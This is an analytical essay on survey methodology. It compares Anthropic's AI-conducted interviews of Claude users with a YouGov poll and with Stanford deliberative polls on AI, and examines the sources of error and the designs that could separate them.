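Participants know what they meant, so it is valuable to ask them whether a summary is accurate. *Habermolt* (2026) automates a version of this test with AI agents, each of which interviews a participant and then represents them in a group discussion. Researchers compared ten ways of writing a joint statement by whether the agents recognised the statement as their own. A procedure in which the agents wrote and voted on statements did best. But an agent may accept a statement that the person it represents would reject, so the participants themselves should make the final judgment.

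A summary can omit a view completely and still have a high approval rate. If it leaves out only a view held by 3% of participants, the other 97% can truthfully say that it represents them. A project should therefore report approval rates separately for people with different views and read the objections.

Vague summaries have an advantage in this test. Nearly everyone can accept "people see both benefits and risks in AI", though a policymaker would learn almost nothing from it, so Zhu and colleagues were right to also ask how informative the summaries were. Some people will also agree out of politeness, like those in the NORC experiment who accepted most of the chatbot's wrong categories.

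Participants can check whether a summary includes their own view, but not how common that view is. Someone with a rare view may be pleased to read that "many people" share it, so that claim has to be checked against the counts.

The test also can't show whether the summary represents people who never took part. Every Claude user in a study could approve a summary stating that most people are hopeful about AI, even if most people in the country are not. To find out what is missing, researchers could ask a random sample of the public to write down their own opinions and then show them the summary. The judges in Zhu and colleagues' study followed nearly the same procedure. If the summary consistently left out the views of people who don't use chatbots, the researchers would know to interview them next.

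## Why did two studies from the same weeks give such different answers?

In the same weeks as the interviews with Claude users, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic, including people who don't use chatbots. This was the first wave of the Anthropic Public Record, a survey Anthropic plans to repeat (Anthropic, 2026). It found that 64% of Americans were worried about AI causing job loss, while 22.3% of interview participants raised jobs or the economy. Because the fieldwork overlapped, news events can't explain much of the gap. Most of it must come from who answered, and from how the researchers asked the questions and recorded and counted the answers.

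### The two designs

YouGov recruited respondents aged 16 and over from its opt-in online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. It set quotas for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity within each state, and the answers were weighted by those traits and by state. Most states had a target of about 1,000 people regardless of their population, so the weights had to correct a very uneven sample. Anthropic gives a national margin of error of 0.6 points, which is what a simple random sample of about 27,000 people would have. The uneven design therefore reduced the sample's precision by about half, but the sample was large enough that the national estimates were still precise.

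To measure fears, YouGov asked respondents to flag the harms that concerned them personally from a list of 20 possible harms, and to rate their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone who chose one of the top four points, "somewhat worried" or higher, as worried. To measure hopes, YouGov asked people to choose their top three from a list of 17, whereas the AI interviewer offered no list for hopes or fears.

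| | YouGov survey | Claude interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 51,993 Americans | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries |
| Worried about jobs | 64% | 22.3% |
| Worried about losing the ability to think | 56% | 16.3% |
| Worried about misinformation | 52% | 13.6% |
| Worries per person | At least 6 | 2.3 |
| Leading hope | Curing disease (48% put it in their top three) | Professional excellence (main want of 18.8%) |

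Anthropic doesn't publish the survey's average number of worries per person, but the results imply a minimum of about six. The shares of respondents who had each of the three most common worries add up to 172%, and at least 25% of respondents worried about each of the other 17 harms. The total is therefore at least 597%, or 5.97 worries per person.

Job loss makes up about a tenth of all worries in both studies, at most 10.7% in the survey and about 9.7% in the interviews. The categories don't match exactly, since the interview category also includes inequality and stagnant wages. Even so, much of the gap seems to arise because people report more worries of every kind when given a list, rather than because of anything particular to jobs.

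### Hopes for the world and wishes for oneself

The results on hopes look just as far apart, partly because survey respondents had three choices and interviewees had one. Curing disease came first in the survey, while only 9.4% of interviewees mainly wanted societal transformation of any kind. If the people who chose curing disease were equally likely to rank it first, second or third, about 16% of Americans would rank it first. Anthropic asked respondents to rank their three hopes, so it could replace this estimate with the real figure.

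The remaining difference probably comes from the interviewer's magic-wand question, which was about the participant's own life. The studies agree on hopes for society. Anthropic reports that interviewees who wanted societal transformation often cited healthcare, ahead of education.

### A rough error budget for job loss

Anthropic has not estimated how much each cause contributed to the 41.7-point gap on job loss. The rough calculation below uses Anthropic's published percentages but is not an Anthropic result.

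| Group and method | Share worried | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All Americans, survey | 64% | |
| Americans who use AI at work every day, survey | 54% | 10 points |
| North American Claude users, interview | 24.6% | 29.4 points |
| All Claude users, interview | 22.3% | 2.3 points |

People who use AI at work every day were less worried than Americans as a whole, and much less worried than people who don't use AI at all, 70% of whom were worried. If Claude users resemble the daily users, the make-up of the sample explains about 10 points. Including participants from outside North America explains another 2 points. That leaves roughly 30 points to be explained by the format of the question, the threshold for "worried", silence, coding, and any other differences between the interviewees and daily users.

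The 10-point estimate uses people who use AI daily at work as a stand-in for the Claude users who were interviewed. The two groups differ, because some Claude users never use AI at work, and daily users at work all have jobs, unlike many other Americans. If half of the interviewees resembled daily users and the other half resembled the average American, 59% of them would have been worried on YouGov's list. The make-up of the sample would then explain 5 points of the gap instead of 10, leaving about 34. The comparison also uses the North American figure in place of an American one, which Anthropic could fix by publishing the figure for the United States.

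How the gap divides between causes also depends on the order of subtraction. The table measures the effect of the sample's make-up on the survey's scale, where percentages are high. Daily users were 84% as likely as the average American to be worried. If the same ratio held in interviews, 29.2% of ordinary Americans would raise the subject, compared with 24.6% of the Claude users. The sample's make-up would then explain 4.6 points of the gap and the other causes 34.8. Neither order is more correct, but in both, the known difference between AI users and other Americans explains the smaller part of the gap.

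### What could fill the other 30 points

Pew Research Center has put both closed and open questions to its randomly recruited American panel. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a closed question from August 2024, in which 28% of adults were extremely concerned about AI leading to job loss, 28% were very concerned and 30% were somewhat concerned. The share who are "concerned" is 86%, 56% or 28%, depending on the cut-off. Moving the cut-off by one step changes the share by 28 or 30 percentage points, which is about as much as the whole unexplained gap.

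In June 2025, Pew Research Center put the open question to adults who rated the risks of AI for society as high, asking them to give the main reason in their own words. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports that 57% of adults gave this rating. Among them, 27% mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections, and 18% mentioned inaccurate information. New Space Economy (2025), summarising the same survey, gives 9% for job loss. As shares of all adults, these are about 15%, 10% and 5%.

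Random samples of Americans, who are more worried about jobs than heavy AI users are, thus produced both the highest and lowest figures for job loss. Part of the difference arises because Pew put its open question only to people who saw high risks, and asked them only for a main reason. But differences between Claude users and other people can't explain this gap, so the way of asking can by itself produce a gap of more than 30 points.

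Older comparisons of open and closed questions show the same pattern. After the 2008 presidential election, a poll asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. According to Pew Research Center's guide to question and survey design, 58% chose the economy when it was on a list, and 35% named it when there was no list. The format can also change how issues rank. KFF's *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?* reports that 58% of likely Republican voters rated the deficit "extremely important" on a list, which put it second. When asked to name their most important issue without a list, 12% named the deficit, and it barely made the top five.

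The lower figure, 24.6%, may be a fair estimate of how many North American interviewees had jobs near the front of their minds. In an experiment reported in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, Geer (1991) found that open answers, on balance, capture the concerns that are important to people.

The threshold and silence may therefore be largely the same cause. Suppose Pew's percentages describe a group of people whom an AI then interviews, and the chance of raising job loss is 60% for those who are extremely concerned, 25% for the very concerned, 5% for the somewhat concerned and zero for the rest. The share who raise it is

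0.28 × 60 + 0.28 × 25 + 0.30 × 5 = 25.3%

The chances are invented, but they show that a survey could accurately report 86% and an interview project could accurately report 25% for the same people. The unexplained 30 points can't be split exactly between the threshold and silence, because mildly worried people are also the most likely to stay silent.

Coding is probably a smaller cause. Anthropic's classifiers counted 22.3% of interviewees as having economic worries when the category was concerns about jobs and the economy in general, and 18% when it was economic displacement mentioned anywhere in the interview. A later analysis by Anthropic put the share at about a fifth. Despite the different definitions, these results span only about 4 points. If coding alone explained the gap between 54% and 24.6%, the classifier would have had to miss more than half of the people who voiced the worry.

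The effect of further selection is harder to judge because even its direction is unclear. The pop-up may have attracted the more hopeful users, which would lower the figure for job worries. But Claude users are probably better educated than most Americans, which could raise it. In YouGov's survey, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job loss than people with a high school education or less.

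### An experiment that would separate the causes

Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty without collecting new data by publishing how many respondents chose each of the five points on the worry scale. To separate the other causes, researchers would need an experiment that varies the population and the method independently. They would draw one random sample of American adults and another of American Claude users, then randomly assign half of each to rate the list of harms and half to talk to the AI interviewer.

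| Who answers | Rates the list | Talks to the AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of American adults | 64% | 30% |
| Random sample of American Claude users | 54% | 25% |

Three of these percentages are the rough stand-ins from the error budget. The 30% is invented, because nobody has published AI interviews about these hopes and fears with a random sample of American adults. With these results, the difference between the list and the interviews would be 34 points among the public and 29 among Claude users. The difference between the public and Claude users would be 10 points on the list and 5 in the interviews. The experiment would directly measure how much the effects of method and population depend on each other, while changing the order of subtraction gives only a rough indication.

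Everyone in the interview groups would rate the same list after the interview. This would show how likely people are to raise job loss at each level of worry, and these measured chances would replace the invented ones above. The interview might change the later ratings, but the researchers could detect this by comparing those ratings with the ones from people who saw only the list. Human coders would check a random sample of the transcripts to estimate the coding error.

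Some people would refuse to talk to an AI, so the researchers should first ask everyone one short question about job loss as part of a different survey. They could then compare the answers of people who later took part with the answers of people who refused. They should also give some respondents a list of 5 harms instead of 20, to see how much a longer list increases the number of worries people report.

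With 2,000 people in each of the four main groups, the margin of error would be at most about 3 points for the difference between any two groups and about 4.4 points for the difference between two such differences, before allowing for weighting. That requires 4,000 interviews, a twentieth of the number Anthropic conducted in one week. Anthropic has already used the interviewer with 1,250 professionals recruited outside its own service. Random samples of the public are also available. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves from a randomly recruited online panel, of just over 1,300 adults each, and breaks down the answers by how much people use AI.

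### Errors in the YouGov survey

The YouGov survey has errors of its own, so it can't be treated as the truth when judging the interviews. It drew its sample from an online panel, and Anthropic describes the population as Americans who use the internet. The results are then weighted to represent all residents aged 16 and over, including people who are offline and could not have taken part.

The weights also cover fewer traits than Pew's, which include party, past vote and frequency of internet use. For job loss, leaving out party matters little, because 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans were worried. A sample with 10 points too many Democrats and 10 too few Republicans would be off by half a point. Leaving out AI use could matter more, since the 64% would be 1.6 points too low if the panel had 10 points too many daily users and 10 too few non-users. Even a randomly recruited panel can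 have nonresponse error. Pew's June 2025 survey had a cumulative response rate of 3%, counting everyone lost since the first invitation to join the panel.

Measurement probably causes larger errors. A list of 20 harms can suggest worries to people, and careless answers usually count as worry, because someone clicking at random on the five-point scale would choose one of the four "worried" points 80% of the time. If one respondent in twenty did this for every harm, 4% of the sample would appear worried about any given harm even if nobody was.

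The figure varies across surveys with closed questions. *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults from August 2025. Anthropic's figure is 64%, and Pew's, with the cut-off at "somewhat concerned", is 86%. The dates, panels and wording all differ, and "worried" may be a stronger word than "concerned". Anthropic correctly labels its 0.6 points as sampling error, but the spread between these surveys better indicates how much the 64% could change under another reasonable design.

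### Conclusions that hold in both studies

The fear that people will lose the ability to think for themselves is the most consistent finding. It ranked second of 20 in the survey and fourth of 13 in the interviews. The related worry about eroding abilities and connections was the most common reason people gave in answer to Pew's open question. Pew also found that 51% of adults were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own.

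Job loss is also a common fear in both studies, ranking first in the survey and second in the interviews. Whether it is Americans' greatest fear about AI depends on which concerns a survey lists. It was not the top concern in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. In Pew's 2024 survey, it ranked sixth of seven by the share of respondents who were extremely or very concerned, well behind AI impersonating people and the misuse of personal information.

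Both studies suggest that people worry more about familiar harms than about AI escaping human control. Survey respondents chose criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue", and existential risk came last among the thirteen main concerns in the interviews. Few people in either study wanted AI mainly for emotional support. Therapy and reducing loneliness were among the lowest-ranked hopes in the survey. In the interviews, personal transformation was the second most common want, but only about a fifth of the people who wanted it, roughly 3% of all participants, wanted help with mental health.

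Some findings come from only one of the studies. In the survey, 71% of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. In the interviews, 14.7% raised concerns about governance, but the standard questions didn't ask whether governments should regulate AI, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

The studies seem to conflict on the link between using AI and fearing it. Survey respondents who used AI daily at work were less worried about job loss than non-users, while interviewees in occupations where Claude does more of the tasks were more likely to mention a threat to their jobs. Both findings can be true, since translators as a group may worry more than plumbers even if translators who use AI every day worry less than those who avoid it. The questions also differed, since the survey was about AI causing job loss in general and the interview analysis was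 about threats to the participant's own role. Anthropic could test this explanation by publishing the survey results broken down by both occupation and AI use.

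## How does a deliberative poll compare, error by error?

The Claude interviews and the YouGov survey both recorded what people said without preparation. Many people have never thought about, say, who should decide where others may wear AI glasses, so their answers may be little more than guesses. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a sample of the public, give its members balanced material and time to discuss the issue, and then survey them again. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, devised the method to measure considered opinion.

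### How the method works

A full deliberative poll has six steps:

1. The organisers draw a sample of the population that is as close to random as they can manage, typically 200 to 300 people for an event held in person.
2. The sample and a separate control group answer the same questionnaire.
3. The participants receive briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee has checked it for accuracy and balance.
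4. They discuss the proposals in small groups with a neutral moderator.
5. Each group writes questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and the experts answer in front of everyone.
6. Participants and controls answer the questionnaire again.

The control group shows how much opinion would have changed anyway:

effect of deliberation = change among participants − change among controls

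If support for a proposal rises from 60% to 75% among participants and from 60% to 64% among controls, deliberation accounts for 11 points. The other 4 points may come from the news or from answering the same questions twice.

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) summarises the strict rules that moderators follow. Moderators don't express opinions, call for a show of hands, seek consensus or correct false statements. These rules limit pressure on participants before they answer the second questionnaire, but they also let a false claim stand unless another participant or an expert challenges it.

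Fishkin's centre organised more than 50 such events in person between 1990 and 2017. It now also uses an online platform, where software does most of the moderating. Each speaker gets 45 seconds, and a visible queue shows who speaks next. A participant who stays quiet for about three minutes receives a private nudge, and the group votes on when to move to the next topic.

Participants don't speak for long. In a 75-minute session with ten people, instructions and the drafting of questions take about 20 minutes, which leaves each person five and a half minutes to speak. Two sessions give a participant about 11 minutes, roughly the length of an interview with Claude. Unlike interviewees, participants spend the rest of the time listening to nine other people.

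### What the public would think

An ordinary poll aims to estimate the average answer people would give today, while a deliberative poll aims to estimate what the whole population would answer on average if everyone had deliberated under good conditions. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call the case for the method "fundamentally counterfactual", because it concerns a better-informed public that doesn't exist.

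A company therefore makes a specification error if it reports the results of the second questionnaire as current public opinion. The error equals the change that deliberation caused, which can exceed 10 points. The first questionnaire is the right source for a claim about current opinion.

The good conditions are also part of the estimand. Different briefings, experts or hours of discussion might produce different answers. Researchers could check the 2021 vaccine surveys against the number of doses given, but no official count can show what 250 million adults would have said after a weekend of discussion that never happened.

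### Three polls on AI in autumn 2025

In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States took part in the Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. AI agents are systems that plan and act for a user, for example by making bookings or payments.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* and Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* report that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. Participants were more open to high-risk uses if the agent protected their privacy and needed their approval before completing an action. They also wanted to be told when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred that agents ask users about their cultural norms rather than guess them from location or language. Neither summary gives percentages from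 before and after the deliberation, so readers can't tell from them which of these opinions it changed.

A month earlier, the lab held a poll on regulation. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. They discussed proposals from a Colorado law on systems that make or support decisions about people, such as decisions in the workplace, healthcare and housing. The page leaves the results to a separate final report. (Gelauff and colleagues cite the same report for an event in September 2025 with 186 participants, so the published records disagree about the date and the numbers.)

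The third poll shows how far opinions can move. In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees, in a forum that Meta organised with the lab. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published their ratings of every proposal on the glasses from before and after the discussion. The last column below gives the change in the average rating, on the lab's usual 0-to-10 scale.

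| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use the glasses there | 62.7% | 80.4% | +1.30 |
| I should control when the AI processes and captures my surroundings | 72.5% | 85.5% | +0.65 |
| There should be no rules for use in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | −1.04 |
| The glasses should always process and decide for themselves what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% | −0.76 |
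| Governments should decide how people use the glasses in public | 31.6% | 38.9% | +0.20 |
| The glasses should work out what to capture, but ask me first | 41.3% | 46.0% | +0.04 |

The first four changes in average rating are statistically significant and the last two are not. Across all 27 proposals about capture and about who should decide, 12 average ratings changed significantly, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

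Some of the rise in support came from people who had previously had no opinion. For the last proposal in the table, the share who answered "don't know" or gave no answer fell from 14.9% to 4.4%. Support among people who gave an opinion was almost unchanged, at 48.5% before deliberation and 48.1% after, so overall support rose only because more people gave an opinion.

A 2017 South Korean poll shows the same thing on a larger scale. Its panel discussed whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, while the undecided fell from about 36% to 3%. Among those who chose a side, support rose only from 57% to 59%. A headline about a 20-point swing would be accurate, but it would mislead most readers about how much the balance between the two sides had changed.

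After the discussions of AI glasses, 79% of participants could define "frontier AI", up from 51%, and 55% knew what an AI hallucination is, up from 38%. But only 13% could say what kind of data language models use, almost the same as before. "Informed opinion" here means the opinion of people who know more about the terms and arguments but still have a limited understanding of how the technology works.

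Meta had sponsored similar polls before. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 forum on chatbots, which had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 controls. The following year's forum had around 900 participants in five other countries, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*.

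### Refusals, dropouts and small samples

Joining several hours of discussion takes more commitment than answering a poll. People who enjoy politics or have free evenings are more likely to accept, so nonresponse error is a serious threat. Organisers usually check for it by comparing participants with the control group before the event. In the AI glasses poll, the two groups had almost the same average age, education and share of women. Their opinions differed significantly on only two proposals, about as many as chance would produce.

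That is reassuring about the effect of the hours of discussion, but it doesn't cover people who refused both the event and the surveys. A stronger check would compare answers to the first questionnaire with answers to the same questions in a high-quality survey.

The poll reached people whom a pop-up inside a chatbot can't. Of its participants, 57.9% spent no time on a typical day using AI tools for work or school. But online events also have coverage problems. Gelauff and colleagues point out that some people lack digital skills or a quiet room, and suggest offering training, as well as stipends for internet access or childcare.

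Attendance is also unreliable online. The platform's designers stopped assigning people to rooms in advance because they couldn't predict who would turn up. For the agents forum, their records show 535 people in the discussion rooms, compared with 503 in the published sample. Those 535 spent an average of 1.7 of the scheduled 2.5 hours there. Some arrived late or missed a session, and some groups may have finished early. The published percentages don't separate people who attended only part of the discussion, and so received only part of the treatment, from the rest.

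Silence is much less of a problem in deliberative polls than in open interviews, because everyone who completes the second questionnaire sees every proposal, and the table shows "don't know" answers.

Sampling error is the obvious weakness. For a question that divides people evenly, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points for 202 participants and 14 points for the 52 from Colorado, even if the sample is random.

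The margin is larger still for the effect of deliberation, because the control group has sampling error too. Suppose support is near 50% and a person's two answers correlate at 0.5. The margin for each group's change is then 0.98/√*n*, where *n* is the size of the group. Combining the two groups gives

margin for the effect = 0.98 × √(1/202 + 1/273) = 0.091

or about 9 points nationally. The same calculation for Colorado, with 52 participants and 67 controls, gives 18 points. The largest rise in support in the AI glasses poll was 17.7 points, so the Colorado groups could reliably detect only an unusually large effect.

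After people have talked to one another, their answers are also no longer independent. If rooms hold ten people and account for 5% of the variation in final answers, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. The 202 participants then provide as much information as 139 people who never met, and the margin of error for the second questionnaire grows to 8.3 points.

Fishkin's defenders can fairly reply that these errors are known and modest. An 8-point error is less than half the 17-point error of the far larger Facebook vaccine survey. A small sample is enough to show that 80% of people support a rule, but not to rank two proposals with 46% and 41% support.

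### Briefings, moderators and the group

Participants learn about the issue mostly from material the organisers chose, so a slanted briefing could shift everyone's views in the same direction, and adding participants wouldn't correct that bias.

Outside reviewers, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Collective Intelligence Project and academics at two Indian institutions, vetted the briefing material for the agents forum. Some of them also answered participants' questions as experts. The material got much more scrutiny than most questionnaires do, but reviewers can miss assumptions they share.

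In Meta's forums from 2023 to 2025, the lab asked ten national samples whether AI had a positive impact on their lives. The share who thought so rose after deliberation in all ten, by between 1.1 and 11.8 points. Perhaps people become less wary of AI once they understand it better. But briefings or experts favorable to AI would also produce ten shifts in the same direction, and some of the rise may come from people who previously had no opinion. The glasses report compares participants with controls only before the event, so its tables can't show how much of the 9-point rise among Americans in 2025 was due to deliberation.

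Researchers could measure the effect of the briefing by asking two committees with opposing outlooks to write separate versions and randomly assigning half of the rooms to each. If support differed by 3 points between the halves, the briefing would be a minor problem, but if it differed by 15, nobody should publish a single figure for considered opinion. The South Korean poll instead surveyed its panel after the presentations and study materials, and again after the three-day session. This separates what people learned by reading from what they learned from each other.

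Group discussion can also distort opinion instead of making it more considered. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups of liberals in Boulder and of conservatives in Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Most groups' views became more extreme and more uniform.

Fishkin replies that these groups lacked the safeguards of a deliberative poll, which mixes people at random, supplies both sides' arguments and doesn't ask for a joint verdict. The evidence mostly supports this. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues examined 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls. They found no strong or regular tendency for groups to become more uniform or more extreme, or to move towards the opinions of their more privileged members. Fishkin invented the method, so an independent replication would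 be valuable. *DeliberationBench* (2026) adds, in its review of the evidence, that deliberation can reduce political polarisation on complex policy questions, though not on symbolic ones mainly about identity. Most questions about AI are still complex policy questions.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three large polls on the Stanford platform, one of which had no control group. The researchers could use the transcripts of that poll to study how opinions change, but they couldn't estimate how much opinions would have changed without discussion.

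The moderator seems to affect opinions less than the briefing might. Gelauff and colleagues describe a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, meet with one by video call, or use the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three conditions. An audio-only study in Nepal mostly confirmed this. The software could still influence opinions. In the AI glasses poll, 20% of participants agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. They may have noticed its nudges, some of which suggest an argument that the group has barely discussed.

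### Who chooses the questions

A briefing can be balanced on every question it covers and still leave out the most important ones. When the lab announced the agents forum, Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* described it as a way for companies to gather feedback on questions the industry was already considering. Guiding questions such as where users see the most value in agents presuppose that companies will build agents.

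The AI glasses poll offered no way to reject the product either. Participants rated proposals about what the glasses should capture and whether users, companies, governments or the AI itself should decide how people use them. None of the 27 proposals was to keep such glasses off the market. Participants could write their own questions for the experts, but the percentages in the results don't cover those questions.

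Revel and Pénigaud put the problem more generally, citing sociologists who regard public opinion as partly an artefact of polling, because pollsters demand answers to questions they framed themselves. Deliberation makes the answers better informed, but participants still choose from a fixed set of options. An open interview is clearly better on this point because it has no such set.

Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, defends public deliberation by contrasting it with small groups inside companies writing the rules behind closed doors. Siu is associate director of the lab that runs the polls, but the argument is sound, though limited. Even a poll with a narrow agenda gives companies information they wouldn't otherwise have. Having several competing sponsors helps a little, since no single company can tailor the questions to its own product, but it doesn't help with questions the whole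 industry would rather avoid. The national poll in October was less exposed to this problem because its proposals came from a state law.

### AI agents in the Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public input into AI, asked people in many countries its own questions about agents. These questions formed the sixth round of Global Dialogues, its recurring series of questions to the public about AI. According to its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the project developed the round in close partnership with the Stanford forum to find out how far people trust agents and which trade-offs they accept.

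The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports the answers of more than a thousand people. About eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes situations, even if asking made them slower. Among people who used AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when the AI made a mistake. Three quarters thought automatic refunds for AI's financial mistakes were very important.

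The two projects agree on the main point, that people accepted agents more readily if they could approve or reverse an action. They otherwise overlap little. The Stanford forum covered cultural tailoring, while the Global Dialogues compared trust in institutions and found that people trusted family doctors most and AI chatbots second. Meta's and Stanford's summaries give no percentages, so readers can't use them to check whether the forum's support for approval was also near 80%.

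The agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be if the two studies were independent. The Collective Intelligence Project advised the Stanford forum, helped vet its briefings and shared its findings with the organisers. A shared assumption about which safeguards to ask about could have produced the same answer in both studies.

The summary of the Global Dialogues doesn't explain how the project recruited participants, but its figures suggest that they were much younger and more urban than the world's adults. It reports that a majority used AI tools daily, with rates of 53% among people aged 18 to 35 and 42% among older adults. If these percentages measure the same thing, nearly three quarters of the participants must have been 35 or younger. By the same reasoning, about four fifths must have lived in cities, where 53% used AI daily, compared with 38% in rural areas.

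The AI glasses poll gives another reason for caution about the eight-in-ten figure. Only 46% of its participants supported glasses that ask permission before recording, while 85.5% supported glasses that record only when the user tells them to. Recording a street is different from paying a bill, and participants rated each proposal separately instead of choosing between them. Still, asking permission looks much less popular beside full user control than beside an agent that acts without asking. A developer who saw only the Global Dialogues result might build a permission button when people would rather give the instruction themselves.

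### The two methods side by side

The table compares a deliberative poll with an LLM summary of interviews with volunteers, the most common design so far.

| Error | LLM summary of volunteers' interviews | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Often large, since one service supplies the participants | Smaller if the frame is the whole population; online events miss some people |
| Sampling | Tiny by the textbook formula, which doesn't apply to volunteers | About 7 points for 202 people, and more after discussion |
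| Nonresponse | People ignore the invitation or never mention a topic | People refuse to give up several hours, or miss sessions |
| Specification | The question may not match the claim in the summary | Considered opinion may appear as current opinion; sponsors limit the options |
| Measurement | Leading follow-ups, politeness, one model for everyone | Slanted briefings or experts, and group influence |
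| Processing | Coding, grouping, translation and prose can all go wrong | Small for closed answers, but present in accounts of the discussions |

Human authors also make mistakes when they write up results. The report on AI glasses says that the share of Americans who saw positive effects of AI after deliberating fell by 9.7 points between 2023 and 2025, but the percentages it gives, 54.4% and 47.2%, are 7.2 points apart. Readers can spot this quickly because both numbers are in the same sentence.

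The methods support different claims:

| Claim | LLM summary of volunteers' interviews | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| A view exists | Good evidence, including for rare views | Good for common views only |
| How common it is today | Weak, beyond the participants themselves | First questionnaire, within a wide margin |
| How common it would be after deliberation | No evidence | Second questionnaire, for that briefing and agenda |
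| How views rank | Depends on who took part, silence and the categories | Reliable for large gaps between listed proposals |
| There is agreement | Weak, because most people weren't asked | Good, if the proposal is specific |
| Why people hold a view | Rich evidence from individuals | Rich evidence from discussions, partly shaped by the briefing |

A sample of 202 people will probably miss a view that one person in a thousand holds, while tens of thousands of interviews can detect it. But the smaller sample is the better source for a claim that most people support a specific rule.

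### Mixed designs

Developers can combine the two methods, most simply by holding open interviews first and using them to set the agenda of a deliberative poll. If interviewees often said that they didn't want cameras on other people's glasses at all, the organisers would have to include that as a proposal or explain why they had left it out. The poll would then measure, in a proper sample, how much support there was for the range of views raised in the interviews.

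AI can also make deliberation cheaper. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that the cost of trained facilitators, venues and payments limits even well-funded deliberative polls to a few hundred people. It proposes using models to summarise contributions, moderate discussions and prompt people to reflect, so that each extra participant would add little cost. The Stanford platform already exceeded the limit the paper describes in 2022, when 7,863 people in 32 countries took part in one event.

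The deliberative poll uses AI cautiously, to support the discussion rather than to summarize public opinion. Models transcribe the discussion, flag abusive language for a human supervisor and track which arguments the group has neglected. They can also merge the groups' questions into a short list for the experts. In the AI glasses poll, participants could ask questions of a chatbot that drew only on the briefing material, and 56.5% did.

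In a 2024 study of AI mediation in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to read each participant's opinion and draft a statement that the group could endorse. Participants criticised the draft and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and their opinions often moved closer together. As Revel and Pénigaud explain, such systems also use a model to predict how each person would rate a draft, so a bad prediction can leave someone's view out. Mediation aims for a statement that people can share, whereas participants in a deliberative poll are told that they needn't agree. A statement that everyone in a group endorses doesn't show how many people would have chosen something else.

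A model can instead help people think before they meet. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), 1,173 people in groups of three discussed one of three disputed American policies by text. Beforehand, some reflected with the help of an AI, some reflected without help, and some watched an irrelevant video. Comparing the first two conditions separates the effect of the AI from the effect of pausing to think. The participants came from an online recruitment platform, and on two of the policies their views were so lopsided that the researchers had to allow groups with nobody on the other side, an imbalance that more AI won't correct.

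In some designs, an AI interviews a person and then speaks for them. The interviewer in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) asks about one thing at a time and ends the interview with its fourth message. This could bring thousands of people's views into a discussion that only a few could attend. But a short interview records what someone thinks now, so the agent has to guess how that person would react to arguments they have never heard.

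The South Korean nuclear poll shows how hard that guess is. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* built 498 agents for each model from real participants' survey records. The agents got the panel's starting opinions wrong and failed to reproduce how those opinions later changed. Letting the agents debate didn't consistently bring them closer to the real panel than having each one reason alone. So far, a model's simulated deliberation is no substitute for people talking, though interviews might give the agents more to work from than survey records alone.

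Researchers could also use a deliberating sample to test an LLM summary. Suppose they draw 600 adults at random, give all of them a closed questionnaire and an AI interview, and invite half to deliberate. Afterwards, everyone repeats the questionnaire and the interview. A model summarises each set of interviews without seeing the questionnaires, and estimates how many people support each proposal.

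The same people gave both kinds of answer, so any gap between the summary and the questionnaire must come from the interview, the coding or the writing, not from who took part. The deliberation adds a second test. If the questionnaires show that support for a workplace rule rose by 18 points, the summaries should show a similar rise. With 300 people in each half, the margin of error for the effect would be about 8 points, small enough to detect an 18-point rise.

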